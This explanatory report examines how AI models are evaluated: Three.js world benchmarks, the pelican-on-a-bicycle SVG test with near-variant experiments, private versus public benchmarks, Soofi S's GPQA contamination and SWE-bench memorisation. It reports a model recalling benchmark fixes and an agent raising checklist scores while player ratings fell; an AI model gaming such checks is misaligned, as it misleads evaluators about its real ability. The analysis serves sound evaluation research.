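The agent had eight steps to explore each page and cost about 400 times as much as inspecting the elements, but it passed weak programs almost as often as programs in general. The judge model that saw only screenshots failed nearly every program, including strong ones. Outside judgements erred in both directions and had almost nothing to do with whether a program satisfied the hidden rules.

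Those rules are an imperfect measure of function, however, because a basketball game could play flawlessly and still fail if it reported the ball's position under the wrong name. Lu and colleagues examined 596 attempts that passed no check on the effects of actions. They attributed 42.8% of the failures mainly to wrong names or formats in the reported values, and 40.8% to actions that did not change those values as they should. When they supplied the report for programs that had left it out, Kimi K2.5's score rose only from 18.2% to 20.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 17.5% to 18.9%. But they did not repair reports that used the wrong names, which were probably more common. The scores may therefore understate how many of the scenes would have worked for a person using them.

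The researchers also wrote three altered versions of each core task, changing details such as the strength of gravity, the number of objects or the wording. Of the five models that attempted these, GPT-5.4 again did best, with 19.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus's score fell the most, from 25.3% to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues caution that the variants measure sensitivity to a changed specification and cannot isolate the effect of memorised templates. The changes differ from task to task, and some may have made the task harder.

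The scores are out of date as a guide to what models can build. Newer models have superseded all nine, and each of the nine had to write its page in one go, without seeing it run. An agent like the one Karpathy used can open the page, notice that a door is stuck and fix it. The finding about outside judgements may last longer, because a viewer sees no more of the code through the canvas when a better model has written it.

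### Reading the code and exploring the world

Hidden rules work for a basketball game but not for a request as open as Karpathy's, because nobody can list in advance the values that a good scene should report. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, October 2026) instead had AI models judge each world twice, once by reading its code and once by exploring it as it ran. The benchmark's single prompt, about 2,000 words long, specifies a Minecraft-style island floating in a black void, with ten regions such as a jungle, a desert and a volcano, and with flowing water, weather, seasons, and day and night.

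A model reads the code and must quote the lines that build each required item. A quotation counts only if it occurs in the file. Bakshi added this safeguard after simpler methods failed. An early version that searched for keywords gave full marks for covering all ten regions to a one-line file that only defined words such as "pine" and "lava".

For the exploration, another model steers the camera to each region and saves a picture. A further check identifies the region from the picture alone, because in one world the steering model had saved a picture of the volcano as the swamp. To count as motion, a change has to show up in the pixels of successive pictures. The judge model reported falling rain in both Claude Fable 5.1's and GPT-6 Astra's jungles, but 38.4% of the pixels changed in Fable's and none in Astra's, so Astra's rain lost the points for visible movement.

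Bakshi graded one world from each of five models, checking both the code and pictures of the worlds for 365 required items in all. The two checks gave different results for 115 items, or 32%. For 105 of these, the file contained code for the item but no picture showed it, and for the other 10, a picture showed the item but the judge had found no code for it. An item missing from the pictures may never appear on screen, or the camera may have missed it.

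To learn whether code or pictures were more reliable evidence, Bakshi made a copy of the highest-scoring world and removed five features, deleting one and leaving the other four in the file as code that never ran. The features had been worth 7.11 points, and a perfect judge would now give them zero. A judge that only read the code gave them 5.44 points, the combined judge gave 3.55, and a judge that only looked at pictures from fixed positions gave 1.67. The picture-only judge was the most accurate here, and its one mistake was to take drifting snow for the missing blizzard. Across the five worlds, however, the judge saw 42 items in close-ups that it had missed in the pictures from fixed positions, many of them small animals and plants.

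Some people publish the source of a demonstration, as Karpathy did. If the source includes a function that draws cacti, that doesn't prove that any appear in the program's desert. To check, a reader has to run the program and go to the desert in the scene.

| Model | Block-built island (of 40) | Contents of regions (of 100) | Physics and motion (of 100) | Total (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 76.29 | 72.50 | 210.79 |
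| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 74.48 | 63.25 | 199.73 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 60.11 | 62.25 | 191.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 65.03 | 58.75 | 187.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 44.25 | 44.75 | 149.00 |

The totals also include two smaller tests, on the placement of regions and on the cycles of days and seasons. All five models earned at least 35 of the 40 points for a recognisable island of blocks, so they barely differ in the Minecraft look that catches a viewer's eye. They differ far more in what the regions contain. Movement was harder than appearance. In the physics test, the models earned 70% of the points for items that only had to look right and 47% for items that also had to move.

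The ranking is fragile because the study used only one prompt and one world per model. A second world from the same model could score quite differently, and Bakshi did not measure how much. The judging is also noisy. When Bakshi graded the altered copy, the verdict changed on 7 of the 32 unaltered items. Bakshi therefore treats gaps of a few points, such as the one between Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, as ties. All the judge models came from Google, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished last, so there is no obvious favouritism, though a smaller bias is possible.

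### When people play the games

A program can do everything in its specification and still be tedious to use. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of Three.js games modelled on commercial ones, had 63 screened players try the games and rate each as a percentage of the original's quality. On the 30 easiest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on an automatic checklist of functions (86.8 against 82.0), but the players preferred Astra's games (46.6% against 40.9%). Across 979 playable versions, the correlation between checklist scores and players' ratings was only 0.174.

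In another part of the study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra revised its games three times. When it worked from the checklist results, its checklist scores rose by about 4 points on average while the players' ratings fell by about 3. When it worked from players' comments, the ratings rose by about 5. Some players rated games they had helped to improve, and without their ratings the gap in ratings between the two methods shrank from 8 or 9 points to 4 or 5. Half the sessions lasted 73 seconds or less, which is long enough to notice clumsy controls but too short to find a fault in the fifth level.

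*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 108 larger game-building tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on tests of whether the games followed their rules, but Astra's expected win rate in blind comparisons was more than twice Kimi's. The best of the four models tested scored 64.7 out of 100 on the rule tests.

These games do not generally look better than they work. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which uses the game engine Godot, found that coding agents scored higher on basic mechanics than on content and presentation. *AAAWorld*'s players gave Astra's easiest games almost the same marks for visual quality (8.4 out of 25) as for playability (8.6). Both the visuals and the play fall short of a commercial game's. Newer models have not closed the gap. On 15 separate tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 48% of the originals' quality, GPT-6.2 Astra 45% and Gemini 4 Neon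 38%.

A game can be worth playing without matching a commercial release. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, writes that models have long been able to make something that looks like a game, and that the challenge was making it fun. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5 changed that. In a few weeks he made four games with AI, without looking at the code, and enjoyed playing them. This is one person's opinion of his own games, but it is based on playing them, which is better evidence than a clip.

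### What a good demonstration establishes

A good demonstration proves that a model can produce such a result at least once. Karpathy's scene shows that Opus 5 could turn a paragraph of prose into an animated 3D world. This would be true even if the model had trained heavily on similar scenes or the scene had been picked from many attempts, because the model still had to write it.

Demonstrations are therefore good at showing when something first becomes possible. Kobsik describes a user who compared a year-old scene by Claude 4 Opus with a new one by Opus 5. The older model had drawn flat blocks of colour, while the newer one, asked for a car on a dirt road, added mud tracks, vegetation and layered lighting. A lucky attempt could exaggerate the difference, but if many people tried such requests on the older model and never got anything comparable, one success is enough to show that the newer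 model can do something the older one could not.

A demonstration with a stated price also gives a rough idea of what the result costs. Karpathy's $10 covers the attempt he showed, but if one such attempt in five succeeds, a good scene costs $50 on average. That is still cheap for someone who wants the scene and can recognise a good one, which is easy with a picture of Middle-earth. But testing five attempts at a simulation that an engineer means to rely on could cost far more than generating them.

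## How can evaluators tell whether a model was prepared for one famous prompt?

A model that does well on a famous prompt only because it practised that prompt should do noticeably worse on similar ones. A near-variant test checks for this drop by comparing the model's results on the famous prompt with its results on similar prompts that nobody had reason to prepare for. The request to draw a pelican on a bicycle is a good case to study because it is well known, it usually costs less than a dollar to run, and people have argued for much of the past two years about whether models were prepared for it.

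Its forerunner dates from 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that builds pictures out of points, lines and shapes. The drawing was crude, which Bubeck took as evidence that "it didn't copy it from the Internet", as he told a conference audience (quoted in *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, Communications of the ACM).

In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about new models, introduced the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and ran it on 16 models. SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write a drawing as code. Willison picked the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed for a model to learn from.

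That second reason no longer held by late November 2026. By then, Willison's blog had 163 posts on the subject (*163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*), and Google had promoted Gemini 4 Carbon with a Three.js game in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

Willison meant his pelican test as a joke, but for about a year better models also drew better pelicans, a pattern that later stopped holding. Willison preferred the pelican drawn by a 21-gigabyte model running on his own computer to the one drawn by Claude Opus 4.7 (*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, 2026). In July, he rated GLM-5.2's pelican above those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he doubted that GLM-5.2 was in Fable's class (*Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, 2026). Preparation could produce such results, but so could ordinary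 differences in how well models draw.

### Would a developer get caught?

The strongest argument that developers are not training for the pelican prompt is that they would get caught. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) promised that if a model ever drew an excellent one, he would test it on "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices". Notably worse results on those would reveal that the developer had trained for the pelican.

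Willison also argued that the best pelicans still looked awful, so any training was going badly. That argument no longer holds. Three months later, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Willison (2026) called that model's pelican probably the best he had seen, and by November he wrote that Gemini's had "all been great for a while".

Willison also quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise a particular score. The denial covers all SVG drawing, not just pelicans, but it comes from one employee of one company and dates from 2025.

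A further argument is that most pelican drawings on the web are bad, so a model that learned from them would get worse. Steve Cosman, a programmer, has published a set of mislabelled drawings to spoil the training data, including a "pelican riding a bicycle" that is really a bear on a snowboard. The argument is fair for models that learn by copying drawings, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which needs a judge model but no good drawings to copy.

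Willison tested the small Qwen model as he had threatened, giving up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing to Opus 4.7's, partly because he enjoyed a comment in Qwen's code about the flamingo's sunglasses. He concluded that Qwen was probably not cheating. In July a critic on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked the same Qwen model to draw a sloth riding a skateboard. The drawing was barely recognisable, and Opus 4.7 did far better. The critic also reported that Grok 4 Fast drew a decent pelican but a very poor mushroom in a rowboat.

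Two people applied the same method to the same model and came to opposite conclusions. Each relied on one or two drawings per prompt, which is too few to tell a weak skill from an unlucky attempt. Their prompts also differed in how closely they resembled the original. A flamingo on a unicycle is another large water bird on a pedalled machine, so training on pelicans might well improve it, whereas a sloth on a skateboard has less in common with the original. Another commenter suspected that repeated drawings by one model differ about as much as drawings by two nearly equal models.

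### A grid of 48 prompts

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, replaced the spot checks with an experiment. It combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts with almost identical wording, including the famous pelican on a bicycle. Seven models, each from a different developer, each drew every pairing three times, for a total of 1,008 images.

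A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three scores. Luna is from the same family as one of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra. If Luna favours that family's style, however, it will raise the scores of all 48 of Terra's pairings, and the study compares scores only within each developer's own set.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 pairings. If developers had trained hard on that pairing, it would more likely rank near the top, but it may also be unusually hard to draw. A bicycle has many parts that must connect correctly, and the judge model found at least one part missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures.

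Castillo therefore used a regression, which splits each score into parts:

score = developer's general level + difficulty of the pairing + pelican boost + bicycle boost + pairing boost + error

The pelican boost applies only to pictures of pelicans, the bicycle boost only to pictures of bicycles, and the pairing boost only to pelicans on bicycles. Each developer has its own three boosts, measured against the average developer. The difficulty term is the same for everyone, so a pairing that all the models draw badly does not lower any developer's boosts. A developer that had prepared for the exact prompt should have a large pairing boost, meaning that its pelicans on bicycles are better than you would expect from its other pelicans and its other bicycles.

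None of the seven models showed a clear boost. The pelican boosts ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, well within the noise. The largest pairing boost was GLM-5.2's, at +0.35 with a p-value of 0.12. If GLM-5.2 had no real boost, noise alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 12% of the time.

GLM-5.2 is also the model whose pelican Willison had singled out, so its result deserves a closer look. An easy check would be to calculate the same kind of boost for the other 47 pairings, most of which developers had no motive to practise. If boosts of 0.35 are common there, GLM-5.2's needs no special explanation. Whatever produced its pelicans seems not to have lasted. In November, Willison compared four generations of the model and found that the pelicans from 5.1 and 5.2 had a distinctive look, while those from 5.3 and 5.4 were much more like the ones from OpenAI's and Anthropic's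 models, and the bicycle from 5.4 did not look as if it could steer.

Only one of the 21 boosts was statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles 0.27 points better than expected, with a p-value of 0.022. But with 21 tests at that threshold, chance alone should produce about one such result (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 / 21, or about 0.0024. Gemini's p-value is well above that.

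The test could easily have missed a modest boost, because its 95% confidence intervals are wide, averaging about ±0.6 points. The reported p-values imply narrower intervals for a whole vehicle, roughly ±0.23 for Gemini's bicycles, so the estimates for the exact pairing must be the least certain. Each of these estimates is based on only three pictures per developer.

### Did the models memorise a scene?

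Some readers of Willison's blog noticed that the pelicans look alike, usually riding from left to right on a red bicycle under a blue sky. This repetition could be a sign of memorised examples. In Castillo's study, all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other pairing faced the same way every time.

That is less suspicious than it sounds, because 60% of all the images faced right, as did 81% of those with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans. Antelopes and pelicans on scooters both faced right in 20 out of 21 images. Commenters on Hacker News suggested that bicycles tend to face right because photographers usually shoot them from the right, where the chain and gears are. Other pairings had different patterns, such as a sun in every image of a flamingo on a boat and scarves on 38% of the otters on planes.

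A commenter noticed that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 placed nearly all their animals on top of the plane but put the otter inside, looking out of the window. An otter using wifi on a plane is a well-known test of image generators, popularised by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Nobody has checked the pattern statistically, and pictures inspired by Mollick's prompt could have reached the training data without any plan by the developers. Still, a near variant of one famous prompt can closely resemble another, as one of the 48 supposedly ordinary prompts did here.

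The wording of variants matters too. Castillo regretted writing "plane" instead of "airplane", because models often drew a flat surface, and one drew an antelope on a plain. A second model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 pictures.

### Training on drawing in general

Castillo's regression compares each developer with the average of the seven, so it cannot detect preparation that all of them shared. If every developer had raised its score for pelicans on bicycles by half a point, the pairing would appear half a point easier to draw. The pairing's low raw ranking is some evidence against a large shared boost, because only six pairings rank below it and without the boost it would score even lower. A small boost remains possible. Running the same grid on models from before October 2024 would help, although many of those drew so badly that all their scores might be close to the bottom of the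 scale.

A more serious limit is that the experiment cannot distinguish training on SVG drawing as a whole from simply having a good model. Such training would improve a developer's cats on boats along with its pelicans on bicycles, and the regression would count the whole gain as part of the developer's general level. Castillo acknowledges this limit, calls such training "SVGmaxxing", and considers it more plausible than training on pelicans alone.

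Google is the obvious candidate. Its February 2026 launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, advertises "website-ready, animated SVGs" that the model generates directly from a text prompt, and notes that they stay sharp at any size because they are made of code rather than pixels. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes a video that Jeff Dean, who leads Gemini, posted at the time. It shows a pelican riding a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine.

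Castillo thinks Google is openly optimising SVG output, though the announcement presents the drawings as a feature and does not explain how the company trained for them. Willison, commenting on Hacker News, also thinks Google has clearly put a lot of effort into SVG. Dean's video is in effect a public near-variant test, run by Google with outputs it chose itself. The video makes training on the single prompt unlikely, but it is little evidence about whether Google trained on animals and vehicles.

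For someone who needs SVG drawings, it hardly matters whether the skill came from targeted training. Commenters on Castillo's study described using models for app icons, plans of flower beds, and drawing a 150-mile circle on a map, all of which are useful either way. Targeted training becomes a problem only when someone treats the pelican drawing as a sign of how well the model will do other work.

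### Moving further from the famous prompt

To detect broader preparation, evaluators have to compare results on the famous prompt with results on tasks that are less like it, starting with prompts about other subjects. Willison (2025) describes a test by Tom Gally with 30 prompts and nine models, all in the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]". The prompts go well beyond animals on vehicles, but a developer could train for that sentence pattern too, as one commenter feared. Another commenter asks for scenes that need correct perspective and have no cartoon animal, such as a chessboard seen from a 45-degree angle or a basketball court as a television camera would show it.

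Evaluators can then keep the subject but change the language. In November 2025 a programmer who posts as beetle_b asked a range of models for a pelican on a bicycle in POV-Ray, a program that turns a written description of a 3D scene into a picture. Willison, in *Pelican on a Bike*, found this harder for models than SVG, presumably because the training data contain fewer examples. Most of the first scripts failed to run, and beetle_b pasted the error messages back so that the models could try again. In many of the finished pictures, the pouch of the beak was detached and looked like an egg floating near the bird, so the models could evidently produce the right parts but not always position them correctly.

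Willison thought GPT-5's picture was the best. When he tried GPT-5 Codex Mini, another model had to repair its code, and the final image was still poor.

If a model ranked near the top in SVG but only average in POV-Ray, that would be useful evidence that it was prepared for SVG. Worse drawings in POV-Ray are not enough, because the language is harder for every model. The 2025 comparison is too rough to establish such a difference in ranking. It had about one picture per model, some models got more help than others, and newer models have since replaced them all.

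The last step is a programming task with no graphics, such as repairing a database. A change in ranking is much harder to interpret here, because models differ in their strengths for many reasons, and a gap between drawing and database work need not mean that anyone trained for drawing. The task must also be hard enough. One commenter has new models finish a half-built program that he keeps private, but nearly all the recent ones do it almost perfectly, so the test no longer separates them.

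| Compared with the pelican in SVG | Preparation it could reveal | Another possible cause of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heron on a scooter, in SVG | For the exact prompt | A chance difference between attempts |
| Chessboard at an angle, in SVG | For animals on vehicles | Weakness at perspective |
| Pelican on a bicycle, in POV-Ray | For SVG | Little experience of POV-Ray |
| Repairing a database | For drawing with code | Different strengths in general |

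Comparisons lower in the table can reveal broader kinds of preparation, but a gap in them is weaker evidence that the model was prepared at all. A careful evaluator would therefore use several comparisons and look for the point at which the model's advantage disappears.

### The same test for Three.js

Three.js now has famous prompts of its own, including the Minecraft clones and Karpathy's Middle-earth scene, which he offered as a successor to the pelican. Willison has given another to several recent models. It asks for a Three.js animation in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn, using real map data. He thought Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon handled the transformation better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators could easily write near variants, with a different city turning into a different machine, but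 a single animation of each would leave the same doubts as the flamingo and the sloth.

A small experiment could separate the effect of practice on a famous game from the effect of practice on Three.js. Each model would build two games, one famous and one obscure, in both Three.js and a less popular library for 3D graphics in the browser. It would build each version several times, and judges would rate the results from 1 to 5. The average scores below are invented.

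| | Famous game, Three.js | Famous game, other library | Obscure game, Three.js | Obscure game, other library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other models | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Model C | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Model D | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Models C and D tie on the famous game in Three.js, 0.4 points ahead of the others. To see where the lead comes from, take the advantage of Three.js over the other library for the famous game, and subtract the same advantage for the obscure game. Statisticians call the result an interaction:

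- Model C: (4.4 − 3.5) − (3.6 − 3.2) = 0.5
- Model D: (4.4 − 3.5) − (3.9 − 3.2) = 0.2
- Average of other models: (4.0 − 3.4) − (3.5 − 3.1) = 0.2

The other models also have an interaction above zero, perhaps because the web has many versions of the famous game written in Three.js. The relevant measure is therefore how far a model's interaction exceeds theirs. Model C's exceeds theirs by 0.3, so most of its lead of 0.4 is specific to the famous game in Three.js, and the remaining 0.1 appears in all four columns. Model D has no excess, but it does unusually well with Three.js whichever game it builds, which suggests practice with the library, or at least a real strength in it.

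This design can therefore detect training on Three.js in general, whereas Castillo's grid could not detect training on SVG, because all its prompts asked for SVG. But it would likewise miss training on browser graphics of every kind, because that would raise all four scores. Only a task without graphics could detect such training.

Would anyone notice Model C's 0.3 points in practice? If the measurement were as noisy as Castillo's, with an interval of ±0.6, the estimate would run from −0.3 to +0.9 and would be consistent with no preparation at all. An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 0.31, from which the chance of a statistically significant result follows:

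| True size of the boost | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 17% |
| 0.6 points | 50% |
| 0.86 points | 80% |
| 1.0 points | 90% |

The test would miss Model C's boost about five times in six. It would miss even a boost of 0.6 points, 15% of the rating scale's range, half the time. With Castillo's correction for 21 tests, a boost would have to be about 1.2 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The lack of a significant result in the pelican study is therefore good evidence against crude preparation by any one developer, but weak evidence against subtle preparation.

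A two-by-two design also needs more attempts per combination than a large grid. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of attempts at each combination, the variance of one pairing boost in a grid with a rows and b columns is

(σ² / n) × a / (a − 1) × b / (b − 1)

The last two factors multiply to 1.37 for Castillo's eight by six, and to 4 for two by two because there are so few other combinations to compare with. If games varied as much as the drawings did, three attempts at each would give an interval of about ±1.0, and it would take nine to get back to ±0.6.

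To have an 80% chance of detecting Model C's 0.3 points, an evaluator would need about 70 attempts at each combination, or 280 per model. If each attempt cost $10, as Karpathy's scene did, testing one model would cost $2,800. Someone would also have to play the games, because pictures don't reliably show whether they work. SVG drawings are far cheaper. Castillo's entire study cost about $80, so a study with eight times as many images would cost around $650. That would be enough images to detect a pairing boost of 0.3 with the same probability.

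## How far do public scores overstate ability on tests that developers have not seen?

Evaluators can test near-variants of a prompt to check whether developers prepared for that prompt. To check whether developers prepared for a whole benchmark, evaluators can compare its results with those of a private benchmark, whose makers keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot easily train on them. A newly written test also works until its questions spread.

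As with the pelicans in POV-Ray, a lower score on a private test is not enough to show that developers trained a model for the public one, because the private test may be harder. But if a model falls several places in the ranking, or loses far more of its lead than the added difficulty would explain, its developers may have trained it for the public test.

Soofi S, an open model that a German research consortium released in July 2026, shows the pattern. The table gives the consortium's own figures for the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval and MBPP are old, public sets of Python exercises. LBPP is a newer set whose makers tried to avoid overlap with training data.

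| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8 | 70.2 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2 | 67.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 32.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0 | 62.8 | 32.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2 | 66.7 | 22.4 |

Every model scores 31 to 43 points lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, mostly because LBPP's problems are harder. But Soofi S drops the most, falling from first place to fourth. Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, scores 1.6 points lower than Soofi S on HumanEval but 7.1 points higher on LBPP.

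Preparation could explain the change in rank, but a model that had never seen a benchmark could also change rank if it were good at easy exercises and weaker at hard ones. Luck matters too, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and Soofi S leads Nemotron by just two or three of them. A change in rank is stronger evidence of preparation when the two tests are similar in subject and difficulty, and when the same change recurs across many models.

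### Reworded questions in the training data

Soofi S is also a rare case in which outsiders could inspect a model's published training data. Soon after the model's release, they found reworded questions from GPQA in the data, including some from the GPQA Diamond set. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the consortium documented the problem in a new version of its technical report in July. The questions were in a collection called QA-base, in both English and machine-translated German.

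The consortium had built QA-base by rewording practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, to teach the model the format of such tests. It meant to use only the questions that each benchmark's makers had set aside for training. GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test set is labelled "train" by default on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, and the consortium's software selected questions by label. The same mistake let in questions from three other tests, which the consortium had not used to evaluate the model. The GPQA questions were therefore accidental contamination in a collection built for targeted training.

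Nobody noticed the contamination while the model was training, because its effect looked just like ordinary learning. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 over the later part of training, with no jump when the reworded questions entered the training data. Over the same period, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

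The consortium originally reported that Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On three related tests of science and general knowledge, Soofi S led by 1.1 points on one and 1.2 on another, and trailed by 0.2 on the third. If its real lead on GPQA Diamond was also about one point, the reworded questions added eight or nine points.

That estimate is rough. On a test of 198 questions, two equally good models would differ by at least 9.6 points about one time in twenty. Soofi S also leads Nemotron by 15 points on a competition mathematics test that is not among the four affected, so a large lead does not have to come from leaked questions.

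The consortium removed GPQA from its results for every model and says their ranking did not change. It now checks each source against a list of portions approved for training, which should prevent the same mistake. It also searches the training data for word sequences shared with its test questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that such filters miss most reworded copies.

Ellamind confirmed the model's overall results on questions it had withheld from training, which is useful evidence, though Ellamind is a partner in the project. Nicolas Flores Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, another partner, told The Decoder that the incident shows the benefits of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in published data. If a developer that keeps its data secret made the same mistake, outsiders would have to infer it from scores.

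### Four months of difference

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. The best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on the private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

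The analysts set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on its release on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysts counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair appeared at several thresholds. This gave them about 110 gaps.

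They assign each gap to the date when the open-weight model closed it. If they used the date when the closed model opened it, recent gaps would look too small, because the figures would include only those that open-weight models had already closed.

Measuring the gap between the two kinds of model in months largely removes the effect of a test's difficulty. Both kinds score lower on a harder test, but each must still reach the same threshold, and the time between them depends on how fast models improve. The extra four months on private tests are therefore better evidence that developers prepared for the public ones than a lower average score would be. The analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models train for public tests, fail to filter the questions out of their training data, or both.

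Other explanations could account for some of the difference:

- **Degraded hosting.** To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A faulty set-up can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. This would widen the gap mainly on private tests.
- **Missing models.** If nobody ran the first open-weight model that could have crossed a threshold, the clock runs too long. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge where a missing model would have changed the result, and dropped those thresholds. They overruled some of its judgements, always to keep a threshold that it wanted to drop.
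- **Luck.** The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to cross early and exaggerates the gap. This can explain the difference between public and private tests only if the private ones are noisier or test relatively fewer open-weight models.
- **Subject.** All three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning tests are private, and they show the largest gaps. Open-weight models may be further behind in reasoning, whether or not the questions are secret.

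The scores for four of the nine public benchmarks come largely from developers or other people who submitted results, often with different settings. Favourable settings could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. A cleaner comparison would use only the three public benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself and the three private ones that a single evaluator ran for every model, but that would leave few data points.

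Some "private" tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, and evaluators have sent questions from the ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models over the internet. Both kinds of exposure could help closed models and so lengthen the measured gap.

Preparation probably explains some of the four months, but nobody knows how much. The figure also leaves out any preparation that helps both groups equally, because both would then reach a threshold sooner. Public scores could therefore overstate every model's ability without changing the gap between the groups. Still, the gap follows much the same course on both sets of tests, with a low point around the release of DeepSeek R1 and growth since then, so public benchmarks evidently still help show which models are better.

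### What happened to SWE-bench

For programming, SWE-bench provides more direct evidence than a comparison of two tests. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

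The projects are public, so the human fixes are too. To test whether models had memorized these fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answer to each task and 15 turns to get the model to reveal it. A judge model rated how much the responses revealed, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer itself.

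In one case, GPT-5.2 reproduced the code change exactly after seeing a short piece of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from only the task's ID.

This proves that some of these tasks were in the models' training data. It is unclear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks the models had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted for it may not do so in normal use.

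Tasks that a model should not be able to solve give a rough estimate of how far public scores overstate ability. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

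OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among the rest. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, which left little room for a higher score without passing faulty tasks.

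GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses based on the project's conventions, so recall probably added less than 6.2 points on these tasks, though it may also have raised the score on fair ones. Faulty tests make the score too low for a model that has not memorized the fixes, but recalling them earns a model credit for skill it may not have.

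OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of models recalling these tasks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A later audit by OpenAI cast doubt on much of that rise. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. These counts led to the estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

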